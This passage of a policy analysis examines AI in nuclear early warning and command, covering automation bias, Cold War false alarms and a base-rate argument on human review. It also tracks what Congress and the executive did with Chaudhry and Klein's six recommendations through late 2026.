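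Cadets are also very different from senior commanders. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, showing them descriptions of AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more when it was more precise and left humans some control. But the survey measured stated trust, not whether officers would catch an error. The result may even be a problem, since officers who trust a system because a human is checking it could check it less carefully themselves.

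The error rate in a nuclear warning centre could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good warning system would be right for years at a time, whereas the AI in the aircraft task was often wrong. But officers work in teams, know how serious a mistake would be and have far longer than ten seconds.

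Faulty automation can contribute to a disaster, and so can a human reviewer who distrusts a system that is correct. In 2003, faulty automated identification by Patriot air defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

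### What officers could check in 1979, 1980 and 1983

People stopped several false alarms during the Cold War, and the evidence they had varied widely. In November 1979, a training tape at NORAD filled screens with what looked like a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles on American displays. Bomber crews started their engines, but the counts kept changing in ways that made little sense, and the sensors again detected no launches.

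In both American cases, the fault was between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check the original sensor readings. That would be much harder if AI had already merged the readings. Hruby and Miller warn that people may struggle to notice an AI error, or to reach their own conclusion, in the time available.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. This time the sensors contributed to the false alarm, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Ground radars could not yet have detected a real missile, so they could not confirm or refute the report. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He treated the alarm as a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors.

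Petrov's case is the best historical evidence that a person can overrule a machine without a second instrument to check it against. But Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine, and the operators of an AI system might not have one. Software trained on Soviet or American war plans could produce a false alarm that looks exactly like the attack its operators expect.

Three successes are also weak evidence of how often people would fail. If reviewers caught only half of all false alarms, they would still have a one in eight chance of catching three in a row. A bad enough failure might also have left nobody to study it, so the known cases may overrepresent successes.

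The outcome also depends on what happens when the person reviewing a warning hesitates. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts at NORAD confirm a warning before they send it to leaders. In Russia, the system alerts leaders automatically, and the duty officer can argue through a separate channel that the alert is a mistake. Both countries have a human in the loop, but a slow or uncertain reviewer delays the alarm in the United States and lets it stand in Russia.

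### When a better machine is no safer

The quality of human review matters because most alarms could be false even when false alarms are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system produces one false alarm a century (0.01 a year), that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system detects 99% of attacks. It would then produce 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real would be 0.00099 / (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 9%.

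Reviewers who catch 90% of the false alarms would let through one every thousand years. If they never rejected a real attack, an alarm that reached the president would still be only about 50% likely to be real.

Suppose engineers then replace the system with one that produces only 0.001 false alarms a year, a tenth as many. If the reviewers trust it so completely that they catch none of its errors, 0.001 false alarms a year still reach the president, and no one is safer than before. If they still catch half, 0.0005 a year reach the president, half as many as before.

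So the new machine helps as long as the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a smaller factor than the machine's errors fall. Chaudhry and Klein are right that having a human at the end of the process does not guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that AI makes warning more dangerous. With these numbers, a machine that made one-twentieth as many errors would be safer even if reviewers caught none of them.

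Human review could also get worse even if officers don't become complacent. A better AI system would presumably remove the obvious false alarms first. The remaining ones would look most like real attacks, so officers would find them harder to reject.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to test trained warning officers over weeks of ordinary shifts, with alarms rare enough that officers come to expect none. They would assign officers at random to one of three displays. The first would show separate sensor readings without AI, as in an older system. The second would add an AI assessment but keep the readings visible, and the third would show only the assessment. Some officers would have three minutes to respond and others ten. Some alarms would have to represent real attacks, since an officer who rejected every alarm would otherwise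 get a perfect score.

The useful results would be how many false alarms pass both the machine and the officer, and how many real attacks either one misses. If officers with both the AI assessment and the readings did better than those with no AI, that would strongly support Strategic Command's approach. If they did worse, Chaudhry and Klein would have the evidence their paper lacks. If only the officers who saw the assessment alone failed, that would suggest a narrower rule, that AI may advise but must never replace the original readings.

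Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have a good chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, researchers would need about 200 false alarms in each group they compared. They couldn't simply test the same officers repeatedly, because an officer who has seen one false alarm will be suspicious of the next. They would also have to isolate the simulation from the live network, because in 1979 a training tape caused a false warning of a Soviet attack.

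## The six recommendations to Congress and the executive branch, and what became of them

Chaudhry and Klein rarely name the office that should carry out a recommendation. Most of the recommendations would need either an order from the president or the secretary of defense, which a successor can undo, or an act of Congress, which is slower but harder to reverse.

| Recommendation | Who could act | What had happened by December 2026 |
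|---|---|---|
| Limit AI in NC3 | President, Pentagon, Congress | Congress enacted a general policy statement in 2024. A Senate committee drafted a ban on AI launch decisions. |
| Human control of all lethal force | Congress | Congress required reports on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee drafted a looser standard than the paper's. |
| No first use and better hotlines | President | No pledge. The US and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. |
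| International leadership | President | US and Chinese leaders endorsed human control of nuclear use in 2024 and, reportedly, human involvement in major military action in 2026. |
| Strict procurement standards | Pentagon, Congress | Congress ordered security and assessment rules, with key deadlines in 2027 and 2028. |
| Research and a risk framework for NC3 | Pentagon, Congress | Congress ordered general frameworks for military AI. FLI funded some outside research. |

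Much depends on the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, when it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, and the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The obstacles were unrelated to AI: Democrats objected to the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and House Republicans had tied the bill to a voter-identification measure already stalled in the Senate.

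The Senate committee's AI rules are a draft that a few negotiators could change or drop. The wording was presumably open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add AI safeguards. The year before, committee leaders negotiated a compromise without a formal conference and released it on 8 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

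### Limits on AI in nuclear command

Chaudhry and Klein never choose between banning AI in the riskiest military decisions and strictly limiting it. They also call for criteria for meaningful human control but offer little beyond asking that people understand how any system in NC3 reaches its decisions.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2023 primer is more useful to officials who need a workable rule. It suggests prohibiting fully autonomous systems and automated retaliation, and strictly regulating AI in early warning and decision support. Its test for meaningful control requires people to be central to the decision, rather than serving only in an "ancillary or oversight capacity". If applied to early warning, this test would rule out the "on the loop" supervision that General O'Shaughnessy favoured for missile detection.

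Critics can object that tight limits would deny officers tools that might make warnings more reliable or keep communications working under attack. Chaudhry and Klein partly answer this by proposing to minimise advanced AI only "where safer alternatives are available". That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to install the AI. But it also requires comparing error rates with and without AI, and nobody has published such a comparison for nuclear warning crews.

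Congress was more welcoming. In section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024, it endorsed the "considered use" of AI to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure. It also stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

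Because of the word "execution", Section 1638 covers human action only after the president has decided. The promise in the 2022 posture review also covered the steps that inform the president's decision, and Chaudhry and Klein worry mostly about what happens before that decision. Congress also attached no spending limit or reporting requirement, so it is hard to see what any official would have to do differently.

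Encode, an AI policy group, says it led the coalition that lobbied for the section. In its announcement, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, vice president Sunny Gandhi says there were previously "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode credits former defence officials, arms control experts and civil society groups, but does not name FLI. It also claims that the law "ensures" human control, which is stronger than the law's text supports.

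The Senate committee's FY2027 draft is firmer. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting. The 2023 bill on nuclear launch had also covered target selection.

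Targeting matters because the president would probably choose from prepared war plans. If AI selected the targets in those plans, a human would still make the launch decision, but software would have influenced how many people died and how the enemy interpreted the strike. A complete ban would also rule out the safer use of AI in peacetime planning. A rule that treated such planning differently from advice during an attack would fit the risk better than a complete ban or the committee's silence. Neither the 2023 bill nor any of these proposals would stop a president from acting on a false warning from an AI system.

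### Human control of every lethal decision

Chaudhry and Klein want Congress to require meaningful human control over any potentially lethal military decision, because a conventional conflict that AI speeds up could turn nuclear. They object to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 because commanders could interpret it to allow very little judgment, and because the Pentagon's leaders can change it.

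Later events have supported the second complaint. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. An update would not necessarily weaken the standard, but the order shows how easily an administration can reopen it.

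On the first complaint, Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. Under this reading, a commander could study an area, decide to send in an autonomous weapon, and then let it operate on its own. This would probably fail the test that FLI's primer sets for nuclear weapons, because the commander has chosen the place but not the individual targets.

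The Senate committee's draft would put the Pentagon's phrase into law instead of replacing it, and would add that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, but Kelly voted against the whole bill in committee.

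These requirements would give investigators something to check, unlike the bare phrase "appropriate levels". But a commander can be responsible for a strike without having had any practical chance to prevent it. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association. It evidently sees human judgement as a condition for adopting AI widely, while Chaudhry and Klein see it as a reason to slow down.

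Chaudhry and Klein's own version has a practical problem. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire back, so requiring a person to approve each shot could get them killed. Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has separate definitions for the "local defense" of a specific area or asset and for targets that are military objects rather than individual people. Distinctions like these would let Congress make an exception for the ship. Chaudhry and Klein mention no exceptions, though a flexible enough definition of meaningful control might allow them.

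So far Congress has mostly required disclosure. The Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The FY2026 NDAA also requires the Pentagon to give notice within 30 days when it waives the directive's review. The Senate draft does not directly address that waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use it.

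### No first use, alert levels and hotlines

A president acting alone could announce a no-first-use policy, and a later president could withdraw it. Chaudhry and Klein expect that a pledge would calm rivals and make inconsistent intelligence easier to spot. For instance, a forged recording of a president ordering a surprise attack would look more suspicious if the United States had credibly promised never to launch one.

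Opponents of a no-first-use policy worry most about allies. Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries rely on American protection that could include a nuclear response to a massive conventional, chemical or biological attack. If the United States ruled out such a response, an ally might feel exposed and consider building its own nuclear weapons. The 2022 posture review considered no first use and rejected it as too risky, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

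Supporters reply that American conventional forces can deter such attacks, and that a threat to start a nuclear war isn't very believable against a country that can retaliate. The paper does not discuss allies. It asks only the United States for a pledge, whereas FLI's primer described a policy for all nuclear-armed states, only two of which, China and India, had adopted one.

Even a fully credible pledge would do little about false alarms. A president who launched because of a false warning would believe the other side had already fired, and so would not be knowingly breaking the promise. Lowering the alert level of nuclear missiles would help more, because a country cannot launch on warning with a missile that takes hours to prepare. FLI's primer included this option and noted that China, India and Pakistan kept warheads separate from their missiles, but the November paper left the option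 out.

There are serious arguments against lower alert levels. In a crisis, two rivals might race to make their missiles ready again, and each might see the other's preparations as a sign of attack. A missile that cannot launch quickly is also easier to destroy in its silo. This matters less for a country whose submarines at sea could retaliate.

Congress is moving the other way. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the Senate committee's draft reinforces an existing prohibition on lowering the alert level of the Pentagon's land-based missiles or deploying fewer than 400 of them. The draft would also authorise two new nuclear weapons for regional use.

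There has been more progress on hotlines. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Senate committee also asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China.

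A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. AI could also make leaders doubt a real call, because the voice might be a convincing fake. FLI's primer therefore called for communications that could withstand disinformation and keep up with AI systems, and cited CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology project, as an example.

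### International leadership and the talks with China

Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to lead by example, adopting good practices for military AI and possibly recommending against its use at critical decision points. They also want it to strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and support the norms behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Supporting those norms would be awkward for the United States, because the prohibition treaty bans the possession of nuclear weapons and the United States has refused to join it.

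The clearest international step came in November 2024, a year after the paper, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Their statement covered the final decision but not the warnings and advice that precede it. FLI's February 2025 framework for AI within NC3 addresses part of what the statement left out.

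Presidents Trump and Xi reached a different understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes no joint text and does not mention nuclear weapons.

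This is broader than the 2024 statement, since it applies to conventional operations, but vaguer. A person could be "involved" by approving a plan that software produced, which Chaudhry and Klein consider a weak safeguard. Bessent even spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping such a promise. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, argued that a promise could still help. In a passage quoted in FLI's primer, the commission called the problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma" and said countries would have less reason to build risky systems if they were confident that others were not building them.

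The commission's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is slightly wrong. In that game, each side does better by automating no matter what its rival does, so trusting the rival would not change its choice. A promise helps only if each side would prefer to keep humans in charge as long as the other does too, which game theorists call an assurance game. Nuclear launch may well be one, because a country that automates it risks starting a war by accident. But each side would still have to believe the other's promise, and would have more reason to if they also told each other how they test their systems.

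### Buying and testing military AI

The fifth recommendation is that the Pentagon audit, stress-test and "red-team" AI before buying it. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Chaudhry and Klein apply the recommendation to all military AI because a fault in another military system could affect nuclear command.

Congress has acted on part of this. Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a security policy for all of the Pentagon's AI, covering dangers such as data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 requires security standards for contractors, and section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification.

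Section 1533 comes closest to the audits the paper recommended. A Pentagon team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A planning tool used by a few dozen nuclear officers could therefore be exempt from assessment.

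These deadlines also conflict with the administration's wish to move fast. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement processes to allow rapid adoption of the most advanced models. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for FY2027 includes a framework for rapid deployment and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

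Speed is a reasonable concern, since a model could be outdated by the time a long review ends. It matters less for nuclear command, where reliability is more important than having the latest model. Careful testing also requires staff. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee would add to that office's duties by having it check that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adversaries who adapt.

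### Research and a risk framework for NC3

Chaudhry and Klein finally ask for a framework for managing the risks of AI in NC3. They also want research on reducing automation bias, keeping decisions at human speed, verifying intelligence and improving NC3 without AI. Nuclear command already uses some AI, so forgoing the research would mainly leave officials less able to judge those systems, although better testing might encourage wider use.

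The oversight section of Gillibrand's bill is the closest Congress has come to such a framework. It would class AI used to select nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch as "high-consequence", and it lists NC3 more generally among the uses the secretary could designate. Before the military used such a system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests, including tests against an adversary where feasible. The Pentagon would also have to document how the system could fail, train people to override it and prepare a fallback. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

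These conditions would apply to software that only advises, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. But they would show how often officers reject a false alarm from an AI system only if the Pentagon tested the officers along with the software.

In section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, Congress ordered a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI across the Pentagon, including safeguards for human decision-making. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before then. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

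FLI has paid for some of the research itself, including the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report and the roundtable behind it. The federation proposes that governments start by using AI for tasks such as finding software flaws, which could give them experience before AI affects a warning or a strike plan. But outside researchers have little access to classified systems or the officers who run them, so the government would have to conduct or sponsor the most useful experiments.

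### Licensing civilian AI

Chaudhry and Klein end by asking for audits and licences for advanced civilian AI, including checks on whether a model could help people spread dangerous disinformation or attack military command systems. They argue that limits on the Pentagon would not stop an outsider from using a commercial model. Licensing American companies would not stop an attacker from using a foreign model, but it could make the most capable American models harder to misuse.

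In June 2026 Trump instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. His executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October 2026 Lawfare, a national security law publication, described how the government has gone further in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system. Officials can evidently delay a model even though developers have no licence to apply for or fixed test to pass.
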